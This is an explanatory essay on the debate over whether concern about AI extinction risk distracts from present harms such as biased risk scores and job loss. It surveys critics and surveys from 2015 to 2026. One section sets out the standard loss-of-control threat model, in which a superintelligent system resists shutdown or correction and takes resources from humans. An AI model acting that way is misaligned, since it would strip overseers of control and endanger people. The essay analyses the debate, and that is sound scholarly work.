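# The argument that extinction-risk concern distracts from present AI harms

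## What the argument says and the two kinds of harm it compares

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does damage, and some researchers believe that a future AI could kill everyone. In its simplest form, the distraction argument is that talk of human extinction takes attention and resources away from the harms AI causes now, so there should be less such talk. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave a short version, urging readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems instead. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) adds a psychological mechanism: misinformation and threats to privacy seem trivial next to annihilation. It illustrates this with the question "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?"

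Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, job loss, surveillance, misinformation and fraud. Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans or permanently takes control from them. Many writers call it existential risk or x-risk, terms that philosophers such as Toby Ord use more broadly, to include a permanent collapse of civilization or an inescapable dystopia. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the AI debate used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. The worst outcome these writers had in mind was usually extinction.

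### A present harm: biased scores

Courts in the United States use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. One such program, COMPAS, turns a questionnaire into a score from 1 to 10. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of these scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that the software gave a medium or high score to 45% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again within two years, compared with 23% of the white ones. Among defendants who did reoffend, the software made the opposite error more often for white defendants, rating 48% of them low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

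Even this textbook case is disputed. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, rejected ProPublica's conclusion that the tool is biased. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend, so the score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Whether COMPAS counts as fair depends on which of these comparisons one thinks should matter to a court.

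In a more recent example, from hiring, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many large employers, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Lawyers at Duane Morris note that the decision does not settle whether the claims are true. The direction of bias can also differ between systems. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, pairs of résumés identical except for the name. The one model from 2023 chose applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models showed a significant gap in that direction, and nine favored typically Black names, by up to 3.01 points. These were general-purpose models answering "yes" or "no" in a test, so the results are weak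 evidence about Workday's product. They do suggest that present harms change over time, and that one documented in 2023 may since have shrunk or reversed.

### An extinction risk: losing control of a superintelligence

The standard example of extinction risk involves superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual reasoning. People find it hard to state exactly what they want, as King Midas learned when his food turned to gold, so a powerful system may end up with a goal that its makers did not quite intend. Whatever the goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it by staying switched on, gathering resources, and keeping the goal from being changed. A system that can improve its own design might also quickly become far more capable. When its makers notice the mistake and try to shut it down or correct it, the system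 has a reason to resist, because they are interfering with its goal. It would probably succeed, since it plans and persuades better than they do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates extinction risk with a machine whose job is to make paper clips, an example retold in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*. If the machine pursued that job without limit, it would eventually take the resources humans need to live, even though no malice was involved. The case rests largely on reasoning about a kind of system that nobody has yet built, which is one reason critics call it speculative.

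AI could also lead to extinction without superintelligence, if people used it to make weapons of mass destruction. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons instead. Misuse of this kind is hard to place in a debate about "now" against "later". An AI-assisted epidemic that killed a million people would be neither a present harm nor an extinction, and both sides tend to overlook the wide range of harms between the two.

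### AI ethics and AI safety

Two research and advocacy communities work on these concerns. AI ethics focuses mainly on present harms, especially fairness, accountability and the power of companies, while AI safety focuses mainly on preventing loss of control and catastrophic misuse. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), both became distinct fields from the mid-2010s. AI safety drew on Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on extinction. AI ethics came out of older research on how algorithms affect society, and grew as companies and governments deployed AI systems and the harm became visible.

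*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the two kinds of harm as competing for scarce attention, preparedness and funding. It compares 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision appeared almost only in the ethics papers. Catastrophic risk and "backdoor" attacks, in which someone plants a hidden weakness in a model, appeared only in the safety papers. Both fields studied how to explain a model's decisions, test models properly and govern them.

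The distraction argument is prominent, but the two communities mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort the papers and checked the unusual cases themselves. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement", meaning work that does not seriously address the other field. Open attacks were rare on both sides, though more common among ethics papers (1.48%) than safety papers (0.34%).

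The groups also don't divide people cleanly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. Co-authors belonged to the same category 83.1% of the time, but among researchers with at least two papers, 51% had work that used the vocabulary of both fields. That figure overstates the overlap, because a safety researcher with one paper touching on fairness counts as "mixed". Still, some people clearly belong to both groups. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a yearly conference for the two communities together, and the safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued in their essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

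### Four events that recur in the dispute

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the loss-of-control scenario to a wide audience. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, released an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter called for research on keeping AI beneficial and did not contain the word "extinction". More than 8,000 people signed it in its first months, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers.

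The Future of Life Institute's second well-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, came out in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive.

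The 2023 documents are not entirely about extinction, though critics often treat them that way. The pause letter warned of propaganda and the automation of jobs alongside loss of control, and its references include both Bostrom's book and "Stochastic Parrots", a landmark 2021 AI ethics paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The May statement is a single sentence and has no such balance. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety called it "crucial" to address the harms that people already feel, but the sentence spread more widely than the press release.

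### Three claims that are easy to mistake for it

People who argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms often also say that extinction risk is unreal, that present harms matter more, and that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products. These three claims may all be true, but they are separate from the distraction argument, and none of them implies it.

Someone who thinks the extinction scenario is nonsense may still consider warnings about superintelligence harmless and see no sign that they hurt the victims of biased software. Such a skeptic also need not think that present harms are serious or that companies overstate what AI can do.

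One can also believe that present harms deserve priority without believing that attention to extinction risk has caused them to be neglected. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)*, posted the day after the May statement, grants that extinction would be bad and asks whether the threat is as pressing as war, disease or climate change. A 2025 essay from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, went further, urging policymakers to understand the threat of extinction but to spend most of their time on more urgent risks.

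A company might exaggerate its chatbot's abilities to investors without mentioning extinction. Someone can object to that exaggeration, still expect real danger from a later system, and have no opinion about which harm deserves more money.

The separation works in the other direction too. A person could think extinction is a real possibility, consider both kinds of harm equally important, trust the companies, and still believe that every newspaper story about killer machines displaces one about surveillance. That belief is a version of the distraction hypothesis, the testable part of the argument, which holds that more talk of extinction risk reduces concern about present harms or action on them. The full distraction argument also recommends that people worry less about extinction. This recommendation requires a further judgment that the benefit to work on present harms would outweigh the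 loss to work on extinction, which depends partly on how likely or important one thinks extinction is.

### What extinction talk might divert, and whether anyone means it to

"Attention and resources" covers public concern, research effort and money, and law-making, which can change independently. The BMJ essay is about public concern, meaning how much ordinary people worry about bias or misinformation after hearing about the end of the world. Roytburg and Miller, summarizing the critics' case, describe talent and funding going to improbable catastrophes while justice for people already harmed is delayed. In law-making, critics fear that legislators will write rules for imaginary machines and leave real ones unregulated.

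Some of these are more limited than others. A legislature has limited sitting days and a foundation has limited money, so competition for them is at least plausible. Worry has no fixed limit. Someone who becomes alarmed about extinction may become more alarmed about AI in general, or may stop caring about smaller problems. Showing that one kind of diversion does or doesn't occur therefore doesn't show much about the others. For example, public concern about bias could hold steady while every new grant goes to AI safety.

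Critics also disagree about whether anyone intends the diversion. An opinion essay in Scientific American described it as a "maneuver", in which corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A writer in Undark, an online science magazine, pointed instead to an incentive: warning of a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from the people who build and profit from AI than dealing with its immediate harms. A sincere executive could respond to that incentive without noticing. In the BMJ version, no one has to intend the diversion, because the problem is that catastrophe "sells too well". Motive and effect have to be established separately, since someone can try to divert attention and fail, or divert it without meaning to.

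### Why "distracts" is a causal claim

The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms means that present harms would have received more concern, money or legislation if people had talked less about extinction. Testing it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened in that case. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, and much of the public debate goes wrong by leaving it out.

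Showing that governments neglected algorithmic bias while extinction was in the headlines would not prove that the headlines caused the neglect. Governments might have neglected it anyway, because companies lobbied against regulation or because the people it hurts have little political power. Likewise, a rise in concern about present harms after 2023 would not rule out distraction, because concern might have risen further if extinction risk had received less attention.

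Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it draws anything away from present harms. For example, a June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages investment in AI and weakens the case for regulating it. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did grow nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction. And even if the fear had attracted some of the money, part of it might have gone into fixing current problems.

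The argument is easiest to defend if attention and money are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one cause gains, another loses. But even with a fixed budget, a gain for AI safety is not necessarily a loss for AI ethics. A donor who gives a million dollars to AI safety has a million less for everything else, including malaria nets, pandemic research and concert halls. If the donor would never have funded work on biased algorithms, the gift takes nothing from AI ethics.

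The effect on public concern is the easiest to test, because researchers can show some people a warning about extinction, show others something different, and compare their answers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Researchers can't observe what parliaments or foundations would have done without the May 2023 statement, so the evidence on laws and money has to come from trends, the timing of decisions, and what legislators and funders were already planning.

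## The first statements by AI researchers and critics, 2015 to 2022

People made the distraction argument for years before anyone tried to measure the effect. It began with machine learning researchers, who build systems that find patterns in data, and with scholars who studied how courts, police forces and hospitals used such systems. The researchers worried mostly about jobs, and the scholars about biased and badly tested decisions.

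### Engineers and job loss

The best-known early voice among the engineers was Andrew Ng, who had helped create Google Brain, Google's deep learning project, and by 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In January 2015, the month of the Future of Life Institute's first open letter, Ng spoke at the RE.WORK Deep Learning Summit in San Francisco. According to 33rd Square's *Andrew Ng on Deep Learning and Technological Unemployment* (2015), the talk covered progress in the field and touched on the unemployment that AI was causing.

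Soon afterwards an interviewer for Splinter asked Ng about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out humanity. In the interview, *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared trying to stop AI from "turning evil" with trying to prevent overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people may colonize Mars one day and some may die from pollution there, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, a timescale that later progress has made hard to defend. He worried more that machines would displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers.

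Ng had technical reasons for this. Translation programs had by then been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet they still translated worse than people who had read only a fraction of it. Ng concluded that humans must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. In September 2015 he told Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labeled examples to match an input, such as an email, to an output, such as "spam". Ng considered this too narrow a form of learning to justify the "hype" about superintelligence. He also guessed that fear of superintelligence had already peaked, but admitted that he might be wrong.

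The Mars comparison gives a reason not to work on extinction risk, but it doesn't show that such work harms anyone else. If the problem is centuries away, researchers who study it today may be wasting only their own time. Ng didn't seem to mind others doing so. In March 2016 he told a conference that he didn't object to committees on killer robots but didn't want to sit on one (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). The phrase "turning evil" also misses the usual argument for extinction risk, which does not depend on malice.

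By 2017 Ng was making a stronger accusation. In The Ringer's *Talking AI Disruption With the Man Who Built Google's 'Brain'* (2017), he said that AI researchers were tempted to "whitewash" job displacement by pretending that the problem was killer robots, which he called "a PR distraction". He repeated the charge at Stanford that spring, saying that Silicon Valley needed to own up to its effect on jobs (Lynch, 2017). That July, at an event that VentureBeat (2017) covered, he described private conversations with business leaders whose new products would each eliminate tens of thousands of jobs at a single company, and said that many of the workers had no idea. He also said there that society was "over-investing" its attention in evil AI and under-investing in job disruption and the changes to education that it would require.

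Ng was well placed to know what companies were planning, and his account of those conversations is useful evidence that people underestimated the threat to jobs. His whitewashing charge is weaker, because in these interviews he named no researcher who had used talk of killer robots to avoid discussing jobs, and the warnings he was answering came largely from people outside the field, such as Hawking. He also didn't want AI to slow down. He expected it to create new jobs as well as destroy old ones, and wanted governments to pay unemployed people to study for the new jobs.

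Pedro Domingos, another machine learning researcher, wrote in *The Master Algorithm* (2015) that people fear computers will become too smart and take over the world, when the real problem is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over". Domingos's joke is about software that makes decisions despite working badly, which was much closer to the second group's concern than Ng's worry about AI that works well enough to replace people.

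### Critics of systems already in use

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, quoted Domingos's line in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, published in Nature in October 2016. Both had helped organize a series of White House workshops on AI that summer. The blind spot they described was that hospitals, courts, banks and employers already relied on AI, but there was no agreed way to assess its lasting effects on the people it was used on.

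As evidence, Crawford and Calo cited a 2013 finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement for a criminal-records search than searches for names associated with white people. They also cited ProPublica's analysis of risk scores, then five months old, and the Chicago police's use of algorithms to produce "heat maps" of the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study published the month before had found that the maps made those people more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime.

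The fourth case came from medicine. Researchers had trained a program on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send home patients with asthma, which makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the records rarely showed them needing further care. The program had no data on the treatment that had kept them safe, so it rated them as low risk.

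These cases vary in strength. Flores and colleagues had disputed ProPublica's conclusion, and Crawford and Calo did not report that the pneumonia program had harmed any patient. Crawford and Calo also accepted that AI might make better decisions than people and might even help detect human prejudice. But the cases show that AI was causing or risking harm in 2016, in ways its designers had not looked for.

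Crawford and Calo thought that the existing responses to such problems were valuable but inadequate, even in combination. They called the usual corporate approach "deploy and comply", in which a company released a product, met the industry's standards and fixed whatever caused an outcry. Google, for example, adjusted its image-recognition software after it labeled a Black couple as gorillas. Some designers went further and consulted likely users about values such as privacy before building anything, an approach known as "values in design". This approach tended to assume that someone would build the system, so it was less help in deciding whether to build it.

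The remaining response was the thought experiment. Crawford and Calo wrote that hypothetical situations had "dominated the public debate" for the past few years, above all the possibility that an intelligent machine would rule or destroy humanity. They were just as critical of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle from 1967 about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Commentators had applied it to self-driving cars, but they argued that it offered little help in deciding how safe such a car should be before it is allowed on the road, or whether the money would do more good in public transport. Their objection was therefore to imaginary cases in general, not only to those about superintelligence.

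Crawford and Calo proposed a "social-systems analysis", which would consider an AI system's possible effects on everyone involved, from the first idea to regulation. For the Chicago maps, researchers would study the history of the police data and ask residents what they thought of it. They would also check whether the police used similar methods to predict which officers were likely to commit misconduct. For the pneumonia program, they would examine the hospital guidelines and insurance rules that had shaped the records. The work would need lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists, and Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies to spend much more on it.

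According to the article's subtitle, fears about the future "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". An editor may have written the subtitle, since it refers to Crawford and Calo in the third person, and the article does little to support it. Crawford and Calo counted no papers, grants or news stories. Even if hypothetical cases did dominate public debate, that would not show what researchers were neglecting or why. Crawford and Calo also complained that even the many researchers who rejected the idea of a "technological singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, supported putting barely tested systems into hospitals and courts. Those researchers can hardly have been distracted by a prospect they dismissed. Crawford and Calo attributed the rapid adoption partly to AI researchers' enthusiasm, which may explain the neglect better than fear does.

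The article also doesn't call for less spending on superintelligence. It makes a good case for more work on present harms, and that case would be equally good if Bostrom had never written about superintelligence.

### Whose fears receive attention

Crawford had made the accusation more directly four months earlier, in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, but that this "hand-wringing" was a distraction from the discrimination companies were building into the software that sorts people and chooses which advertisements they see. Of these early statements, her remark about money comes closest to a measurable claim, although in the opening passage where she makes it, she does not say where the money would otherwise have gone.

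The article is best known for its explanation of why the debate had developed this way. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom an artificial "apex predator" was perhaps the biggest threat. For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". This is a plausible account of how an agenda forms, since people tend to notice the dangers that could affect them. But it doesn't establish whether superintelligence is dangerous, and extinction would also kill marginalized people.

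Later work examined the history of this idea. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argued that fear of superintelligence draws on an old habit of equating intelligence with dominance, and connected AI ethics with research on intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism. On this view, people who believe that the clever are entitled to rule will expect a cleverer machine to rule them. That may explain some of the fear, but the loss-of-control argument does not depend on that belief.

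### Floridi and the world's other problems

In spring 2015, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a broader complaint. His paper *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* ridiculed two imaginary churches. "Singularitarians" believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it could dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent this or make it benign. "AItheists" believe that computers can never think, so there is nothing to worry about. Mittelstadt and Wachter later made a case similar to Floridi's at the same institute.

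Floridi directed most of his criticism at the first church. He wrote that humanity would be in trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did. His point was that a scenario can be logically possible and still be too far-fetched to plan for. He was also unimpressed by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because exponential growth usually levels off. He borrowed a joke from The Economist, which had calculated from the growth in the size of farmed turkeys since 1929 that they would be as big as humans in 150 years.

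Floridi wrote that he used to find the Singularitarians funny but had come to think them "irresponsibly distracting". He said they had a "rich-world preoccupation" that ignored the real evils oppressing humanity, such as environmental disasters, financial crises, intolerance, terrorism, famine and poverty. None of these is a harm done by AI. Elsewhere in the essay he warned that people might misuse digital technology, but his charge of distraction compares superintelligence with all human suffering. By that standard, much of AI ethics might also look like a rich-world preoccupation, since biased advertisements are a small problem next to famine.

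Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, urged readers of the Financial Times to stop worrying about science fiction and focus on the challenges that AI actually poses. He argued that existing technology was no more a step towards true AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, published in the magazine Aeon that May, he compared the future of AI to a dark room, where people could panic about monsters or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. His example of an existing problem was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Within 16 hours it was praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft removed it.

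A 2016 reply in The Next Web to the Financial Times essay called Floridi a "Mickey Mouse" philosopher and argued that an event can be possible even if it has never happened. It also appealed to Moore's law, though Floridi had already answered that the law measures computing power, which is not intelligence. The exchange was about whether superintelligence could exist. Neither side offered evidence on whether fear of it had taken attention or money from anyone else, and Floridi's version of the distraction argument depends almost entirely on the fear being absurd.

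### From 2017 to 2022

Not everyone accepted that one concern had to give way to the other. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a guide for teachers, included superintelligence among several ethical topics and called it a low-probability problem with extremely high stakes. In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* discussed the balance between near-term and long-term risks.

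By 2021 the distraction argument was familiar enough to appear in lists of standard objections to AI safety. The survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) separates three claims that early critics had often combined. The first is that superintelligence is too far away to study, which was Ng's point about Mars. The second is that climate change, pandemics or injustice matter more, as Floridi argued in 2015. The third, which is closest to Crawford's view, is that bias, unemployment and opaque decisions should come before a technology that doesn't yet exist. The survey answers the second claim by saying that a safe superintelligence might help solve those other problems too. This will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence to arrive and today's research to make it safer.

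One version of the argument had little to do with present harms. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) accepts that AI could cause extinction or the collapse of civilization, but attributes the danger to less capable "savant" systems that already existed. It argues that fear of superintelligence was distracting people from a nearer catastrophe, which is compatible with wanting more attention for extinction risk.

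Floridi (2022) hardened his earlier position in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, calling the debate "a digital opiate for the masses". He wrote that current and foreseeable machines have zero intelligence, like an abacus, and that adding more zeros would still give zero. He now considered it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios while 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, compared Floridi's writing with Bostrom's and found hidden assumptions and values in debates about the long-term future of AI.

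The most systematic record of expert opinion from this period is a set of 25 interviews from the summer of 2020. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, asked scholars in computing, the social sciences and the humanities which stories about AI were common and which were missing. The paper reports a view that stories about superintelligence and existential risk, "while important", may distract from pressing issues. One interviewee thought the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made the subject easy to talk about but did not make it the greatest risk.

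The interviewees disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, so believing that the topic was a distraction did not depend on thinking superintelligence impossible. They felt that the topic drew attention away from AI's opportunities as well as its present harms, and many wanted more stories about AI's uses in art, medicine and education. One scientist was as annoyed by stories about the threat to jobs as by stories about extinction, and called both "completely untrue, broadly". Ng had accused others of hiding the threat to jobs, but this scientist saw that threat as part of the hype.

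Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believed about AI stories, not the stories themselves. The interviewees had no special knowledge of what the public would have worried about if *Superintelligence* had never been written. They also expected people to think first of surveillance and privacy when they thought about AI, which gives some reason to doubt that extinction had crowded out all other concerns.

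## The argument's spread after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Before 2023 the best-known warnings about extinction came mostly from people outside AI research, such as Bostrom and Hawking, and critics like Ng could reply that the engineers knew better. That reply stopped working in the spring of 2023. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, announced that he was leaving Google, mainly so that he could criticize it freely, according to Swoboda and colleagues. At the end of the month the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which had more than 350 signatories when Goudarzi (2023) reported on it that day. By October politicians had taken up the subject in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, as the philosopher Huw Price (2023) noted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

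These events also gave critics new reasons to object. Governments were beginning to write rules for AI, so which dangers they heard about mattered more than it had in 2015. Some of the people warning them also now ran the companies the rules would apply to.

### Replies within days

On March 31, 2023, little more than a week after the pause letter came out, Gebru and her coauthors on "Stochastic Parrots", which the letter had cited, rejected it. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, was published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded, and traces the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the three dangers they considered most pressing: companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission,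 synthetic text and images spreading oppression and unreliable information, and power becoming concentrated in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Her point resembles Crawford's 2016 remark about affluent men and apex predators. But Mitchell worked in the industry, as chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

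DAIR responded to the May 30 extinction statement the same day by recirculating its March reply. Dylan Baker, an engineer there, argued in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* that hypothetical risks distract the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". A day later, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. The challenge is fair, but an executive who expected rivals to carry on regardless could sign sincerely and keep the data centers running.

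### Nature's two reasons

In June, Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Because Nature is one of the world's leading scientific journals, the editorial made the distraction argument respectable among scientists who had not taken part in the dispute. Swoboda and colleagues find two reasons for the argument in the editorial. The first is that talk of all-powerful machines leads countries to race to build them, which makes a catastrophic war fought with AI weapons more likely, and also helps companies attract investment and escape regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and shut out everyone else.

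Nature's fear of an AI arms race is an odd reason to concentrate on the present, because a catastrophic war would also be a speculative future disaster. The complaint about who dominates the discussion is easier to accept, but a government could address it by inviting more people to speak, without dropping the subject of extinction.

Price attacked the editorial on different grounds, arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that the seals in its rockets could fail in the cold. Price thought Nature was dismissing experts such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell without nearly enough expertise to be sure they were wrong. The principle is sound, and it supports giving extinction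 risk some attention even if the chance is small. It doesn't establish how much attention to give, or whether that attention has come at anyone else's expense. Price wanted the same people to work on both kinds of risk, and called the polarization between the camps "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

### Hanna and Bender's case

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Emily Bender, the linguist who had co-written "Stochastic Parrots", made a fuller version of the argument in their Scientific American essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which called the industry's warnings a "maneuver". The existing harms they listed included wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, as well as discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They also objected that companies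 had built chatbots with work taken from artists and authors without payment, and with the labor of badly paid contractors who read traumatic material all day to label it.

Hanna and Bender also tried to explain how claims about extinction gained authority. They wrote that companies publish research that nobody outside can check, such as OpenAI's technical reports on GPT-4, and that "AI doomers" then cite this "junk science" when they try to focus the world on machines that go rogue. They proposed that policymakers rely on peer-reviewed work about what automated systems do to people, including social science research.

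They had a good case about secrecy, since OpenAI would not describe the data it had used to train GPT-4. Later models have made it very hard to defend their claim that language models are "enormous Magic 8 Balls" with no ability to reason. But most of the harms on their list don't depend on that claim. For example, a false match from a face-recognition system can put an innocent person in jail whether or not language models can reason.

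### What the critics thought was being diverted

Many other people made the argument in 2023 and 2024, and they worried about different losses. Some thought legislators were being misled. Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems, said in June 2023 that a "sci-fi narrative" drew people away from tractable problems they could start on immediately. Joy Buolamwini, who researches bias in face recognition and founded a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, said that October that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her claim is the most testable of these because resources and legislative attention can both be counted.

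Others argued that extinction risk distracted public debate. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face), told the newspaper El País in April 2024 that concentrating on a "dramatic idea" drew attention away from things that matter now. Swoboda and colleagues quote her as calling the extinction scenario "very unlikely and speculative", so in her view focusing on it brought little benefit. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction "an absurd use of our time and the public's mindspace".

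In November 2023, the month of Britain's AI Safety Summit, Nick Clegg warned against letting "proximate challenges" be "crowded out" of regulators' agenda by speculative and "somewhat futuristic" predictions. Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was then Meta's president of global affairs.

By 2023, critics of the industry were no longer the only people making the distraction argument. Gomez and Clegg, who made it too, were senior executives at AI companies. Their statements fit awkwardly with the view, held by Gebru and others, that the industry spreads fear of extinction to protect itself. If that view is right, the two were arguing against their own interest. They may have seen that interest differently, since rules meant to prevent a catastrophe would fall on firms that build large models.

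### What AI researchers worry about most

Statements like these are weak evidence of what most AI researchers think. The most ambitious attempt to find out is a University College London survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers, and it analyzed 4,260 completed responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

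Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use came up in 10.6%, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and the effect on jobs in 7.1%. The researchers' views also resembled the public's more than the team had expected. Choosing from a list of possible negative effects, the researchers and a sample of British adults agreed on the top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

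This is good evidence that few AI researchers put extinction first. It supports AI ethics less than it seems to, because only 4.5% named bias, the field's central concern, hardly more than named extinction. The team also had a separate category for worries about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will act on human values and stay under human control, which 4.0% named. Together with existential risk, that makes up to 7.4%, about the same as jobs, though some answers may have been counted in both categories. Asking for one top worry also doesn't show how seriously people take other risks. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still write "misinformation" because it is almost certain to happen.

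The results also depend on who responded. Women, who made up 18% of the sample, were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). Half of the researchers thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, was inevitable. About 5% of that half worried about extinction or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Fewer than one in twelve of those invited began the survey, and more than three quarters of the sample worked at universities or research organizations. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the answers also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they reply. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Some respondents may therefore have overlooked a danger they had never examined,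 although the people who study it most closely may have been the most inclined to fear it.

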